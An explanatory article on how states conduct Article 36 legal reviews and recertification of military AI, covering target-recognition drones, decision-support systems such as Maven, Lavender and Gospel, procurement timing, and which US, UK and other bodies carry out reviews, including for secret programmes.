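# Legal review and recertification of military AI systems

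## What a legal review is and what AI changes

A legal review is a state's formal check of whether its armed forces can use a weapon, or a way of fighting, in line with the state's international obligations. Lawyers carry it out, usually within a defence ministry or one of the armed services, and they should finish before the weapon reaches the troops. They mainly apply international humanitarian law, which limits how the parties to an armed conflict may fight and protects people who take no part in the fighting. A review can end in approval, refusal, or approval with conditions on where, when and against what the armed forces may use the weapon.

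Military AI reaches these lawyers in two main forms. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. A decision-support system is software that proposes or ranks targets or actions but leaves the decision to a person. No treaty deals specifically with either, so reviewers work with rules that states wrote for older weapons. States met in Geneva in November 2026 to discuss autonomous weapons but failed to open treaty negotiations (Løvold, 2026, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*). No international body verifies military AI as inspectors verify chemical weapons, so Goussac and Liivoja, in *Legal Reviews of Military AI*, regard national reviews as the main way for a state to show others that it can use its systems lawfully.

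### What Article 36 requires

The clearest legal basis for these reviews is Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty on the protection of victims of international armed conflicts. A party to the Protocol that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a "new weapon, means or method of warfare" must determine whether the Protocol, or "any other rule" of international law that binds that party, forbids using it "in some or all circumstances".

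The phrase "in some or all circumstances" matters a good deal for AI. International law bans some weapons outright, such as poison, but most weapons are lawful in some uses and unlawful in others. *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons* (Lawand 2006), written for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), concludes that reviewers cannot judge a weapon apart from how its users expect to use it. Reviewers need to consider only the weapon's normal or expected use, not every possible misuse, since a soldier can misuse almost any weapon. The phrase "any other rule" extends the review beyond humanitarian law to other areas, such as human rights law and environmental law.

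The Protocol does not define a weapon, a means or a method of warfare. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and the article 36 legal review*, sets out the usual readings:

- A weapon is an instrument for carrying out attacks, which the Protocol defines as acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or defence. For some states this takes in software that disables a computer network or deletes data.
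- A means of warfare is equipment that is not itself a weapon but has a direct effect on a force's offensive capability. Buchan includes software that picks out people or buildings for attack, and leaves out a ship's navigation aid.
- A method of warfare is the general way in which forces use a weapon or a means, such as bombing from high altitude or sending drones in swarms.

United States policy calls for review only of weapons and weapon systems, not of means and methods more generally. Targeting software could therefore need a review in a Protocol state but not in the United States.

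Article 36 does not set out a review procedure, name a reviewing body or require states to publish their findings, and states usually keep their reviews secret.

### Who has to carry out reviews

The Dutch government's treaty register on Overheid.nl lists 175 current parties to the *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949*, including Russia, China, Ukraine, France and the United Kingdom. The United States, Iran and Pakistan signed in 1977 but never ratified, and Israel, India and Türkiye are not listed. Whether states outside the protocol must also review their weapons is a separate question.

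One argument relies on customary international law, which binds states without a treaty. Custom arises where states follow a practice widely and consistently because they believe the law requires it. *The development of new anti-personnel weapons* (2017) makes the simplest case for custom, that Article 36 is "not new law" but a written version of the older duty to carry out treaties and customary rules in good faith. Buchan describes a second route, in which international courts have sometimes inferred custom from very wide membership of a treaty, and the inference is stronger when successive treaties repeat the rule. Buchan cites the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, which banned small explosive projectiles, as the forerunner of Article 36. But the passage that Lawand reprints from the declaration gives this little support. In it, the signatories kept open the option of reaching a later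 understanding about future improvements in armament, which is a plan for joint talks and not a duty on each state to examine its own weapons.

State practice provides even weaker evidence of a customary duty to review weapons. Buchan cites a 2019 count that found fewer than 20 countries known to review new weapons, so most parties to the Protocol are probably in breach of it. The practice of states outside the treaty should carry special weight, because parties may conduct reviews only because the treaty requires them. Of the states outside it, only the United States and Israel are known to conduct reviews, and neither accepts a customary duty to do so. Israel calls reviews the best instrument for ensuring that it uses lawful means of warfare. The United States calls them a best practice and told the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute that it "does not consider customary law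 to require these reviews as such", as quoted in the Lieber Institute's *Field-Modified Weapons under the Law of War* (2023). According to the same article, some scholars still find a customary duty narrower than Article 36, but the case for the full duty as custom looks weak.

A better argument relies on the Geneva Conventions of 1949, which every state has joined, rather than on the Protocol or custom. Under Article 1, common to all four conventions, states undertake "to respect and to ensure respect" for them. The ICRC holds that a duty to review new weapons follows from this promise. Goussac and Liivoja explain why in terms of due diligence: a state that fields a military AI system without assessing whether its forces can use it lawfully has not taken a reasonable step to prevent violations.

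Buchan accepts that common Article 1 requires a review but considers the duty narrower than Article 36, because it applies only before fielding and covers only compliance with humanitarian law. Goussac and Liivoja point out that common Article 1 mentions neither "new" weapons nor any stage of procurement, which makes it a more natural basis for reviewing software that is hard to classify or that changes after the armed forces start to use it. The two readings conflict over what happens after fielding, and Goussac and Liivoja's is stronger on that point because a promise to ensure respect for the law still applies after delivery. The weakness in basing a review duty on common Article 1 is that a duty to reach a result does not obviously require a particular procedure. A state could say that it ensures respect through training and legal advice to commanders instead.

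The dispute has had less practical effect in the United States than one might expect. The US Department of Defense (the Pentagon) established formal weapons reviews in 1974, three years before the Protocol existed, and Sweden did so in the same year. The Pentagon's Directive 2311.01 now requires a legal review of every new or modified weapon, and the US Army has its own regulation on the subject. Whether a state has joined the Protocol is therefore a poor guide to whether it conducts reviews. Because the US practice rests on policy, the United States remains free to narrow or drop it by its own decision.

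### The basic rules on attacks

Whatever the source of the duty, reviewers have to apply three rules that govern attacks in war.

Distinction means that forces may direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, not at civilians or civilian objects. It also prohibits indiscriminate attacks, meaning those not directed at a specific military objective. Whether an attack breaks the rule depends largely on what the attacker knows. In an example Buchan discusses, a soldier who hears rustling and fires blindly into dense woodland has probably broken the rule, but a soldier who fires into the same wood while crossing enemy territory, after receiving intelligence that an attack is planned from the wood, probably has not.

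Proportionality applies when an attack on a military target is also likely to harm civilians. It forbids the attack if the expected harm to them would be excessive compared with the military advantage the attacker anticipates. There is no fixed ratio, so the judgment depends on the value of the target and the scale of the likely harm.

Even when an attack passes that test, the rule of precautions requires the attacker to do everything feasible to reduce harm to civilians. For example, a commander might wait until fewer people are nearby or choose a smaller munition.

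All three depend on the circumstances at the time of use, and the commander normally applies them. They still matter to a review done years earlier, because some features of a weapon make compliance harder wherever it is used. Lawand gives the example of a weapon with a very wide destructive radius, which forces could hardly use against a target in a crowded town without breaking the law. The reviewer of such a weapon should attach conditions to its use, which the armed forces then write into their rules of engagement or operating procedures. A system's approved conditions are the targets, places, times and manner of use that its review has cleared.

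### Four decisions that people confuse

A military AI system, such as a drone carrying a model that recognises tanks, needs several approvals. A legal review is only one of them, and people outside the process often confuse one with another.

In technical certification, engineers first decide whether the drone meets its technical specification. They might check how often the model finds a tank at a given range, or whether the aircraft flies safely in high winds. Lawyers need the results, but a pass does not settle the legal question, because the specification may set a target for finding tanks without limiting how often the model mistakes a tractor for one. Buchan also separates the two, writing that Article 36 does not require a review of a weapon's efficiency, or an ethical, policy or cost review.

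The drone's software also needs permission to run on a military network, which the Pentagon calls an "authority to operate". The official who grants it accepts the security risks of connecting the system, such as an intruder getting in through it or the data it holds being exposed. Software that is safe for the network can still pick out the wrong people as targets.

The legal review assesses whether the army can use the drone lawfully in its normal or expected role, and under what conditions. It covers the type of system and its planned use, not individual strikes.

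Once the drone is in service, a commander may want to use it against a column of tanks parked beside a village. The commander can ask a military legal adviser whether that attack would be lawful. Article 82 of the Protocol requires parties to make such advisers available, and the United States has not objected to this article, though it has objected to many other parts of the treaty. The adviser relies on the earlier review but cannot treat it as clearance for the strike, since a lawful weapon can be used in an unlawful attack. An adviser who does not know the conditions under which the drone was approved cannot tell that the commander is about to breach them.

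### A shell and a target-recognition model

A single review before fielding works well for an artillery shell. Engineers can test-fire a sample to measure how far the rounds scatter and how widely the fragments fly, and later shells of the same make will behave in much the same way. The approval holds until someone alters the shell, and it is usually easy to judge whether the change calls for a new review. According to the Lieber Institute article, a modest increase in range should not necessarily require one, but a modification that makes the round scatter submunitions should.

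Test results for a target-recognition model are a much less reliable guide to its performance in other conditions, because its error rate depends on what its sensors detect. Buchan imagines an armed ground vehicle that accurately distinguishes combatants from civilians at low speed, on stable terrain and in good weather, but does far worse when it travels fast over rough ground in bad weather. A reviewer can use that finding to set the conditions in which the vehicle may be used, provided that the testers tried it in bad weather.

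The model is also hard to predict outside the conditions of the test. Its developers cannot always explain why it classifies an object as it does, and Buchan warns that without an explanation, a good record in trials "may be more luck than judgement". The training data may be incomplete or biased. An enemy can also exploit the model's weaknesses, for instance by changing the look of a school bus so that the software mistakes it for a military transport. Goussac and Liivoja add that the company that built the model often holds information that would help a reviewer foresee such failures, and may not want to share it.

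An AI weapon may also need a new legal review after a software update. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*, by US Army officers Andrew McKee and Christina Colclough, describes a scenario from a 2025 symposium in which an enemy puts tyres on its tanks and friendly sensors no longer recognise them as military objectives. The remedy is a software update, which troops may need within hours. Under US Army rules, a modification that substantially changes a weapon's intended use or anticipated effects invalidates the original legal opinion. Retraining the model to recognise tanks with tyres on them doesn't change its intended use, but it may change its effects. The new version might mistake a lorry loaded with tyres for a tank, and nobody can know without testing it again. Some systems also continue to learn in service, so their behaviour can change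 without an update. Developers can prevent this by freezing the model between releases, but it will still need updates as the enemy changes tactics.

The contrast with the shell is limited, because a shell's lawfulness also depends on where the gunner aims it, and no review has settled that in advance. But the gunner and the commander choose the target, and a legal adviser can question them before they fire. In an autonomous weapon, software determines part of that choice after launch, so reviewers have to address in advance questions of distinction that lawyers could once leave to the day of the attack.

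## Deciding which systems need review, and when

Armed forces use AI to schedule vehicle repairs, sort drone footage, propose targets and steer weapons. The first of these rarely raises a question under the law of war, and the last always does. Because Article 36 leaves its key terms undefined, each state has to decide for itself where reviews should start. Four questions, asked in order, settle most cases:

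1. Is the system a weapon, or part of one?
2. If not, does it shape how the armed forces use force?
3. Is it new to this state?
4. Has its purpose changed?

A system needs a legal review if it is a weapon or shapes the use of force, and it either is new to the state or has a new purpose. Lawyers disagree most about decision-support systems, which can strongly influence a strike without firing anything.

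### A munition that picks its own targets

A small drone with a warhead might circle over a battlefield until its software recognises a tank, then dive into it. The drone is plainly a weapon, but reviewers have to decide how much of the equipment around the warhead is part of the weapon.

The *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the UN group of government experts on lethal autonomous weapons (GGE on LAWS), describes such a weapon as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technological components. Buchan reports that the Netherlands and Switzerland take a similar view. If a state buys a targeting sensor as a critical component of a missile system, they hold that its reviewers must consider the sensor when they review the missile. Buchan treats Israel's Iron Dome air-defence system as one weapon system because it identifies incoming rockets and fires at them in one continuous process.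 By the same reasoning, the drone's camera and recognition model are part of the weapon.

This matters most in the United States, which reviews only weapons and weapon systems. A 1979 US Army definition that Buchan quotes covers only operating components with "a direct injuring or damaging effect". Read strictly, it could leave out this drone's camera and model, which would make little sense because the warhead hits whatever the model selects.

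The drone also has to be new, but only to the state concerned. Belgium reviews "all weapons that are not yet in the Belgian arsenal", according to a Belgian officer's account published by the ICRC. The United Kingdom reviews equipment that another country's forces already use, even if that country has carried out its own review. One reason, according to Buchan, is that sellers may overstate a weapon's accuracy. Another is that the buyer may plan to combine the weapon with equipment or tactics that the seller never considered. The two states may also have joined different treaties.

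A weapon already in service can count as new again if it changes enough. Buchan says the change must be material, such as modifying defensive cyber software so that it can pursue attackers into their own networks. Making a drone lighter to save fuel would not qualify. The UK Ministry of Defence sets a lower threshold and promises further review after "any change" in a system's use or capability. Buchan adds that a state must review a weapon again when the state's legal obligations change, so a future treaty on autonomous weapons would require its parties to review drones they had already approved. Frequent software updates make the threshold much harder to apply, which is a problem for recertification.

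### Maven and the dispute over decision support

The US military's Maven software, now called the Maven Smart System, started as a tool for analysing video. *Designing Lawful Military AI* (Assaad and Dorsey, 2025) describes how its operators experimented with it and later used it for targeting. Maven does not injure anyone by itself and is not a component of any one missile, so the case for reviewing it under Article 36 depends on whether it is a means or method of warfare.

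Buchan counts targeting software as a means of warfare, including three systems that Israel used in Gaza. Lavender combines data to mark suspected members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad as potential targets, Gospel does the same for buildings, and Where's Daddy? tracks people to their homes. Human analysts check Lavender's and Gospel's suggestions, senior intelligence officers choose the targets, and other staff plan the strikes. Buchan holds that all three systems still need review because they help people identify whom and what to attack.

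Sari and Evans (2026), in *The military use of AI and the law of armed conflict*, define means and methods of warfare more narrowly. They count equipment as a means only if a weapon needs it to operate as intended, and they define a method as a technique, such as aerial bombardment, for delivering a physical effect. Software that merely informs a commander's decision is therefore neither, and they compare it to a computer on which staff prepare slides for a targeting meeting. But if a system's proposed targets go straight to other units to strike, with no further decision in between, the decision to attack is automated, and they accept that there is a reasonable case for calling that a method.

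The narrow view has the advantage of a clear limit. Buchan quotes a test under which a surveillance system needs review if it collects and processes "information used in the targeting process". Taken literally, the test could cover a weather forecasting system. Buchan excludes terrain-mapping software, although planners also use maps to choose targets.

But Sari and Evans develop their definitions while interpreting a different rule, the commander's duty to choose means and methods of attack that reduce harm to civilians. That rule naturally concerns the options for carrying out a strike. Article 36 refers to means and methods of *warfare*, and its purpose is to catch legal problems before equipment reaches the troops, so there is less reason to limit it to the equipment that directly inflicts the damage.

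The exception for automated strikes is also hard to apply in advance. Sari and Evans themselves call the line between supporting and replacing human judgment "at best fluid". A commander who relies on software to learn whether civilians are present may still sign the order, but the software has supplied a fact on which the lawfulness of the attack depends. If staff under pressure start to approve every suggestion within seconds, the system moves close to the exception even though its code has not changed, and a reviewer working from the manual would not know.

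Looking at individual functions instead of the whole product helps reviewers decide what needs review. *Stop Saying “AI”* (2026) treats decision support for processing intelligence separately from systems that nominate targets, and Maven has done both. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2025), also by Goussac and Liivoja, recommends a functional approach to scope, in which reviewers list what the system does, ask whether international law regulates each function, and check whether the armed forces can comply with the relevant rules when they use it. Sorting video for a training archive would raise few questions, but proposing a building for attack raises the question of whether the building is a military objective, however lawyers classify the software.

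The functional approach is the better guide for a state that wants to prevent unlawful attacks. Sari and Evans would probably accept much of it as policy, since they say that decision-support systems can raise serious legal concerns and warn the UK not to rely on Article 36 reviews alone. The remaining dispute is whether Article 36 requires a state to review such systems. A voluntary review is easier to drop when commanders want the software quickly. Basing the duty on common Article 1, as Goussac and Liivoja do, would partly solve this problem.

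US policy does not clearly require a review of Maven, because the software is hard to describe as a weapon or weapon system. On Buchan's reading, a party to the Protocol that bought similar software would have to review it. Sari and Evans's reading would require a review only if strikes followed automatically from the software's output. Assaad and Dorsey consider the change in Maven's purpose decisive. They call it "intention creep" and argue that a system approved for one use may fall outside that approval once operators use it for another, which triggers a new review.

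Requiring review of such systems would not be enough to prevent harm. Assaad and Dorsey think that Lavender and Gospel could in principle have passed an Article 36 review, and that the problem was how forces used them, especially the speed and volume of targeting. A useful review would therefore need to cover how people use the software, including how much time analysts get to check each suggestion.

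### A language model that moves from the office to targeting

A defence ministry does not need a legal review to buy a general-purpose language model for drafting letters and summarising meetings, because the model is neither a weapon nor a tool for deciding how to use force. *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence* (Goussac and Boulanin, 2026) similarly excludes logistics, policy work and personnel management from its definition of a military AI capability, because most such uses do not raise the same concerns under international law.

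A year later, intelligence staff give the same model a set of reports about a town and ask it to rank the buildings that enemy commanders are most likely to be using. Buchan discusses a similar change of purpose, in which a state develops surveillance software for its police and later decides that it would be useful in an armed conflict. Once the state makes that decision, it must review the software. The same reasoning applies to the language model when the armed forces decide to use it for targeting. On Sari and Evans's narrower reading, Article 36 would still not apply as long as a commander makes a separate decision to attack, although the commander would have to check that the ranking was reliable.

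Nobody may tell the lawyers about the new use, because staff can begin it by typing a different kind of question, with no new purchase to approve or new version to test. The example is realistic, since Sari and Evans mention large language models that power Maven. A ministry could reduce the risk by stating, when it issues office software, that staff must not use it to select or assess targets until lawyers have reviewed that use. It would also need some way to check that staff follow the rule.

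### What reviewers can decide at each stage

Buchan expects the depth of a review to vary across the four stages that Article 36 names, because reviewers have much less to examine when the weapon is only an idea. For the target-seeking drone, the stages might work as follows:

- During study, lawyers can check whether any treaty bans this type of weapon and identify the rules that will be hardest to meet. A light review is enough. Some states also consider how the law may develop, to avoid spending money on something a treaty may soon prohibit.
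- During development, engineers have a design and some test results. Lawyers can look more closely at whether the drone distinguishes tanks from civilian vehicles, and can still ask for changes, such as a way for the operator to call off an attack.
- At purchase, the buying state has to judge whether the seller's evidence covers the places and targets it has in mind. It can require further tests or decline to buy.
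- At adoption, just before the drone enters service, lawyers settle its approved conditions. If they reviewed the drone thoroughly at an earlier stage, this can be a short exercise.

In the United Kingdom, the first formal review takes place at what the Ministry of Defence calls "initial gate", when it commits money to developing a specific capability. This timing works for projects that the ministry starts itself. But many AI products are already half finished or complete when they reach this stage, because companies develop them with private investment and look for a military customer later. Anduril, a US defence company, advertises that "we don't wait for our customers to tell us what they need."

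Article 36 binds states, so a company that develops a weapon independently has no duty under it to review the weapon. Buchan notes that the company's home state may have to examine the weapon anyway, for instance when it considers an export licence, but by then the design may be mature. Article 36 also does not prohibit a state from developing or owning a weapon that it could not lawfully use. A legal flaw can therefore remain in a design for years before a reviewer has any reason to look for it.

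Sari and Evans write that when the reviewer finds a flaw late, the ministry can pay for a redesign, which takes time, or restrict the system's use, which may remove much of its military value. In extreme cases it has to abandon the system. If the drone turned out to confuse tanks with farm machinery, for example, a reviewer could limit it to open desert, but an army that bought it to fight in farmland would have little use for it. Sari and Evans also expect late findings to distort the legal advice, because calls for a convenient interpretation of the law will grow stronger the more a ministry has spent and the more urgently it needs the system. Outsiders cannot tell how often this happens because states keep most reviews secret.

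### Staged review and faster procurement

One answer is to link legal advice to each decision to continue. *Good Practices in the Legal Review of Weapons*, a guide by Goussac, Liivoja and four colleagues that the Lieber Institute article previewed, takes this approach. The guide draws on states' submissions to the UN expert group and on consultations with officials, companies, civil society and academics. Governments have also been comparing their methods directly in a series of expert meetings that began in Sydney in 2023. *Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) records the third meeting, where officials presented their national practice.

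Under the staged approach, an official deciding whether to authorise the next stage of development or purchase receives legal advice alongside technical, operational, strategic, policy and ethical advice. If the lawyers conclude that the normal or expected use of the system would be unlawful, their advice should override any advice in favour of using it. If they conclude that this use would be lawful, with or without conditions, the official can still stop the project for another reason.

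Staged review works best when the stages are distinct. Goussac and Boulanin divide a typical purchase into six phases, from assessing the military need to reviewing the result, but find that for AI systems these phases frequently overlap and repeat. Governments are also shortening the timetable. In 2023 the Pentagon set out, through its Replicator initiative, to field several thousand cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. Under its 2024 procurement model, Britain aims to deliver a basic version of a system quickly and improve it in service, so a review at initial gate would examine only part of what the troops eventually receive.

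Ukraine has gone furthest in letting individual military units decide what to buy. Units can order directly from an online marketplace with more than 1,000 products, including autonomous drones. Products reportedly go through a legal and ethical review before Brave1, the state body behind the marketplace, funds or lists them, though few details are public. Reviewing products before they are listed makes sense because hundreds of units can place orders and individual units are unlikely to have the necessary experts. However, this review does not cover changes a unit makes to a drone after delivery. In April 2026 the ICRC brought legal advisers, soldiers and engineers together in Kyiv to discuss reviews under these conditions, according to HLS PILAC's *Legal Review of Weapons in the Context of Decentralized Development* (2026), a notice from Harvard Law School's programme on armed conflict.

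### Telling companies what the law requires

A state can avoid finding some legal problems late by telling companies its legal requirements before they design a product. The UK government's *UK weapon reviews* (2016) describes a 2015 forum at which officials from 14 states discussed reviews among themselves and, in open sessions, with procurement teams and defence companies. A newer proposal is to give all potential suppliers, including start-ups that have never sold to an army, requirements they can build into a product from the start.

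Sari and Evans find the British guidance lacking in this respect. The Ministry of Defence devotes almost 50 paragraphs of its AI directive to ethics and three to law, and tells developers to get their own legal advice. Most small technology companies have no lawyer who knows the law of armed conflict, and even a company that hired one could not settle how the United Kingdom interprets its obligations. For example, a developer may need to know what level of certainty the software must reach before it labels a person a lawful target, but Sari and Evans point out that nobody has agreed whether a "high level of certainty" means a probability of 0.72, 0.81 or 0.98. The ministry's legal reviewers would be well placed to help, but they have little spare capacity and no mandate to advise industry in general.

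Goussac and Boulanin want states to publish what they expect of suppliers, including acceptable error rates, confidence thresholds, documentation and test methods. The purchasing contract can then specify what the supplier must deliver and prove. Companies would waste less money on products that no law-abiding state can use, and reviewers would receive better evidence.

Companies and their investors want to move fast and may object to legal requirements as another source of delay, but this is a weak reason to wait because a redesign after the review would delay them longer. The more serious objection is that the law sets no single threshold. Sari and Evans explain that a headquarters planning a strike at a time of its choosing can verify its target more thoroughly than a patrol under ambush, so a published error rate that suits one situation may be too loose or too strict for the other.

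States can still specify features that help the user comply with the law in either situation. Sari and Evans analyse a British training example in which a decision-support system recommends a strike based on flawed data about civilian movements, without warning the commander that the data is uncertain. A ministry can require that warning without settling on 0.72 or 0.98, and a developer can add it far more cheaply at the design stage than after delivery.

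## Choosing the reviewers, including for secret systems

Article 36 obliges a state to review its weapons but leaves it free to choose the reviewers. Buchan notes that several states reportedly have standing committees, but a state can also form a committee for a single weapon or give the job to one official in its defence ministry. Even a commander in the field could conduct a review with the help of a legal adviser. The Tallinn Manual 2.0, a 2017 study of how international law applies to cyber operations, reports that most of its experts thought a legal adviser's advice could substitute for a formal review.

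Such an informal review is hard to defend for an AI system. Reviewers have to understand how developers trained the system and what the test results mean, and they may need to question the company that built it, though Buchan does not expect them to be engineers. A commander and a legal adviser near the front probably lack that knowledge and cannot easily reach anyone who has it. The states whose arrangements are public mostly rely on specialists, whom they place inside each armed service, in one central team or on a committee.

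### Lawyers inside each US service

The Pentagon has no single reviewing body. In its answers to a questionnaire from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, the U.S. Department of Defense (2017) explained that its policy requires an authorised attorney to conduct each review but does not prescribe one procedure, so the services have written their own rules.

In the Army, the Judge Advocate General, the service's most senior uniformed lawyer, is responsible for legal reviews. Army Regulation 27-53, *Legal Review of Weapons and Weapon Systems* (2019), requires developers and buyers to submit weapons to the National Security Law Division in that officer's headquarters, or to another office that the Judge Advocate General designates. The regulation covers off-the-shelf purchases and rapid fielding, so even a finished commercial drone that the Army buys urgently needs a review.

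The Navy also gives the task to its Judge Advocate General. Under the 2011 Navy rule that the Pentagon described in its answers, the command requesting a review had to send the lawyers a memorandum in "commonly understood language". The memorandum had to list the weapon's parts, explain how they worked, state exactly how the Navy planned to use the weapon, and compare its accuracy with that of similar weapons the lawyers had already reviewed. That comparison would help less with target-recognition software than with a new shell.

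The U.S. Air Force sends most weapons for legal review to its Operations and International Law Directorate, under its own Judge Advocate General. The current rule is Instruction 51-401, *The Law of War* (2018). A request for review must describe the weapon and its guidance process, the intended use, and the expected effects. It must include all the tests, computer modelling and laboratory studies that support the description of those effects.

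The Air Force directorate starts work when a programme office asks it to. The service's acquisition chief has to ensure that the lawyers see every new weapon, every modification, and any use that earlier reviewers did not reasonably contemplate. The last category would include using a drone against lorries when lawyers had cleared it for attacks on tanks. But the lawyers rely on someone else to notice the change and report it.

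The Pentagon's General Counsel coordinates significant legal questions about weapons reviews, including those on autonomy. Lawyers in the military services often share their reviews and ask colleagues in other services to agree with their conclusions. When several services buy the same weapon, each must still obtain its own review, and the Air Force does not treat an opinion from another service or country as binding. Separate reviews duplicate some work, but they are useful for AI because a model that the Army has tested over farmland may behave differently when the Air Force uses it over the sea.

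The structure has also been fairly stable on paper. In August 2026, *DoW Issuances*, an official list from the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Pentagon), still included the 2020 directives on the law of war and on acquisition and the 2023 directive on autonomous weapons.

### What a US reviewer can and cannot decide

The Stockholm institute asked the U.S. Department of Defense whether a reviewer's decision is binding and whether anyone can appeal against it. The department gave the same answer to both questions: an attorney provides a legal opinion, and an unlawful acquisition would be inconsistent with the department's policy of complying with international law. By this reasoning, an unfavourable opinion should stop a purchase, but the lawyer has no explicit veto. The department also did not say who would settle a disagreement between the lawyer and the official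 who wants the weapon.

A reviewer acting alone generally cannot attach conditions to a weapon's use. The reviewer can recommend training, doctrine or rules of engagement, but other officials set these through other procedures, sometimes on the advice of different lawyers. These rules typically apply to a whole class of weapons, such as mines, rather than to one model.

That arrangement suits AI poorly. Two drones may carry identical warheads but use recognition software with different weaknesses. If one can tell tanks from farm machinery only in open desert, the order restricting it to open desert has to apply to that drone, and perhaps to one version of its software. A general instruction on attack drones would be too loose for the weaker system or needlessly strict for the better one. The reviewer's advice becomes an approved condition only if another official turns it into an order naming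 the system.

The reviewers' independence also depends on the people above them. US law forbids Pentagon officials to interfere with the independent legal advice that the Judge Advocates General give to the leaders of their services. But it does not guarantee their jobs, and in February 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dismissed the Judge Advocates General of the Army and the Air Force. The dismissals may make lawyers more reluctant to give unwelcome advice on an expensive programme, though they do not show that anyone has influenced a weapons review.

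Army officers have a more practical complaint, which is that one central office cannot keep up. McKee and Colclough, writing for the Lieber Institute, call the Army's process "a single point of failure" and suggest several ways to spread the work:

- A brigade's legal adviser could draft a review while the unit is still experimenting with a weapon, and leave final approval to the central division.
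- The central division could review a basic system once and let lawyers at a regional headquarters review later modifications.
- A board within the division could set priorities and fast-track urgent cases, with AI software to help sort the requests.

The second proposal looks the most useful for AI weapons. Regional lawyers would start from a full review and examine only what had changed, although they would still need engineers and fresh test data. The first proposal makes it harder to keep the review independent, because a brigade lawyer works for the commander who wants the weapon. Final approval by the division would reduce that problem in peacetime, but McKee and Colclough would allow approval at lower levels during combat operations, when the pressure to approve is greatest.

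### Central teams, committees and Israel

In the United Kingdom, serving lawyers from the army, navy and air force conduct reviews together at the Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre, a Ministry of Defence think tank. A single team can apply the same reading of the law to all three services and build up experience with AI faster than three small offices could. The team's weakness is its limited capacity, as Sari and Evans found when they considered whether it could also advise industry. JSP 936, the ministry's 2024 directive on AI, adds senior officers who are responsible for the safe and ethical use of AI in their parts of the ministry, but their work does not replace the legal review.

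Australia similarly relies on lawyers within its defence department. Sweden and the Netherlands use standing committees. Sweden's Delegation for International Humanitarian Law Monitoring of Arms Projects combines legal, military, medical and technical expertise. Swedish authorities that plan to develop or buy a weapon must notify the delegation, and they can appeal its decision to the government. The Dutch committee advises the defence minister, who makes the final decision.

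A committee is attractive for reviewing AI because an engineer on it can challenge a developer's account of its test results, while a lone lawyer might not know which questions to ask. But a committee is slow to assemble, and its members cannot easily reconvene each time a supplier changes the software. The Swedish appeal also lets the government formally overrule the experts. This is not necessarily a defect, because a minister who has to overrule a committee openly within government takes responsibility for the decision, whereas an official who quietly sets aside a lawyer's advice may leave little record of it.

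The body's form probably matters less than its access to relevant technical help. A central legal team with its own computer scientists could work as well as a committee, and a committee whose technical member specialises in ballistics would be little better at assessing a neural network than lawyers alone.

Israel is not a party to the Protocol, but Buchan counts it among the states that conduct reviews, as do Goussac and Liivoja. However, the 2016 statement to a UN meeting that Buchan quotes only endorses reviews. It does not describe who conducts Israel's own, who can request them or whether the armed forces must follow the reviewers' advice. Israel has used the AI systems Lavender and Gospel on a large scale, and outsiders cannot tell from the statement whether anyone reviewed either system before use.

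### Reviewing a programme that few people may know about

Military lawyers routinely handle classified information, but a special access programme is open only to people specifically admitted to it. An older U.S. Army rule, *AR 380-5 Chapter XII Special Access Programs*, provided that nobody would gain access "simply because of rank, title, or position". Officials had to keep the number of people small and determine that each person's access would clearly benefit the programme.

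Under such a rule, even a service's top lawyer has no automatic right to see a secret weapon. Someone has to grant a reviewer access, and the people who run the programme may be best placed to propose one. They have good reason to do so, since a weapon that turns out to be unlawful is of little use. But a manager with a tight deadline may prefer to wait.

The U.S. Air Force names the reviewer in advance. The Deputy General Counsel for Intelligence, International and Military Affairs, in the Air Force's civilian legal office, reviews weapons and cyber tools within special access programmes, while uniformed lawyers review everything else. The civilian office consults the uniformed lawyers "as appropriate", and the programme manager keeps a copy of the review in the programme's file. Because a published rule fixes which office does the review, a manager can't choose a lawyer who is likely to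 approve the system. However, the uniformed lawyers may never see the most unusual weapons.

The Air Force also sets a different deadline for secret weapons. Lawyers must review an ordinary weapon at the earliest possible stage, including research and development. They must review a secret one no later than when its "potential becomes manifest". That phrase is vague for conventional technology and vaguer for AI. A research team might train a model to recognise vehicles in satellite images, then find that it can guide a munition. One official could say that its potential as a weapon became manifest at the first successful test, and another that this happened only when someone connected the model to a munition. By the later date, the team may have settled the training data and much of the design.

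The U.S. Army's published rules are less specific about who reviews secret weapons. *AR 70-1 Adaptive Acquisition Framework* (2024) applies the Army's ordinary purchasing rules to special access programmes unless a programme's charter exempts it, and names a special programmes directorate as the contact point for highly sensitive acquisitions. An exemption would not by itself remove the need for a legal review, which Pentagon directives and Regulation 27-53 require, but it could remove some of the routine steps at which an official would normally ask whether the lawyers had been consulted.

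### When engineers cannot tell the lawyers everything

A reviewer who is admitted to a secret programme may still not learn enough. Suppose a secret drone uses a recognition model whose training images came from a separate intelligence programme. The reviewer may have access to the drone but not to the images, and the drone's engineers may not be free to describe them. In that case, the reviewer cannot tell whether the images included civilian lorries that look like the enemy's.

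Besides classification, Goussac and Liivoja list trade secrets, fears of legal liability and a shortage of technical expertise among reviewers as obstacles. These can combine in a secret programme. A company might withhold its training method to protect its business, the programme might withhold the source of the data to protect an intelligence method, and the lawyer might not know enough about machine learning to see what is missing.

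US rules give reviewers some help in getting information. Under the Army regulation in force in 2017, the Judge Advocate General could request more information from the developer, the Army's Surgeon General or any other part of the Pentagon. The Air Force instruction requires every request for review to include the relevant test results, and requires the acquisition chief to help the uniformed lawyers obtain information on a weapon's characteristics and accuracy. It does not require anyone to give the same help to the civilian lawyers who review secret programmes, though they may need it more.

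Nor does the instruction explain what a reviewer should do if an office refuses. A lawyer in that position has three reasonable options:

- Ask for a colleague with the right access to inspect the missing material and report on the points that matter.
- Limit the approval to the uses that the available evidence supports.
- Decline to give an opinion until the information arrives.

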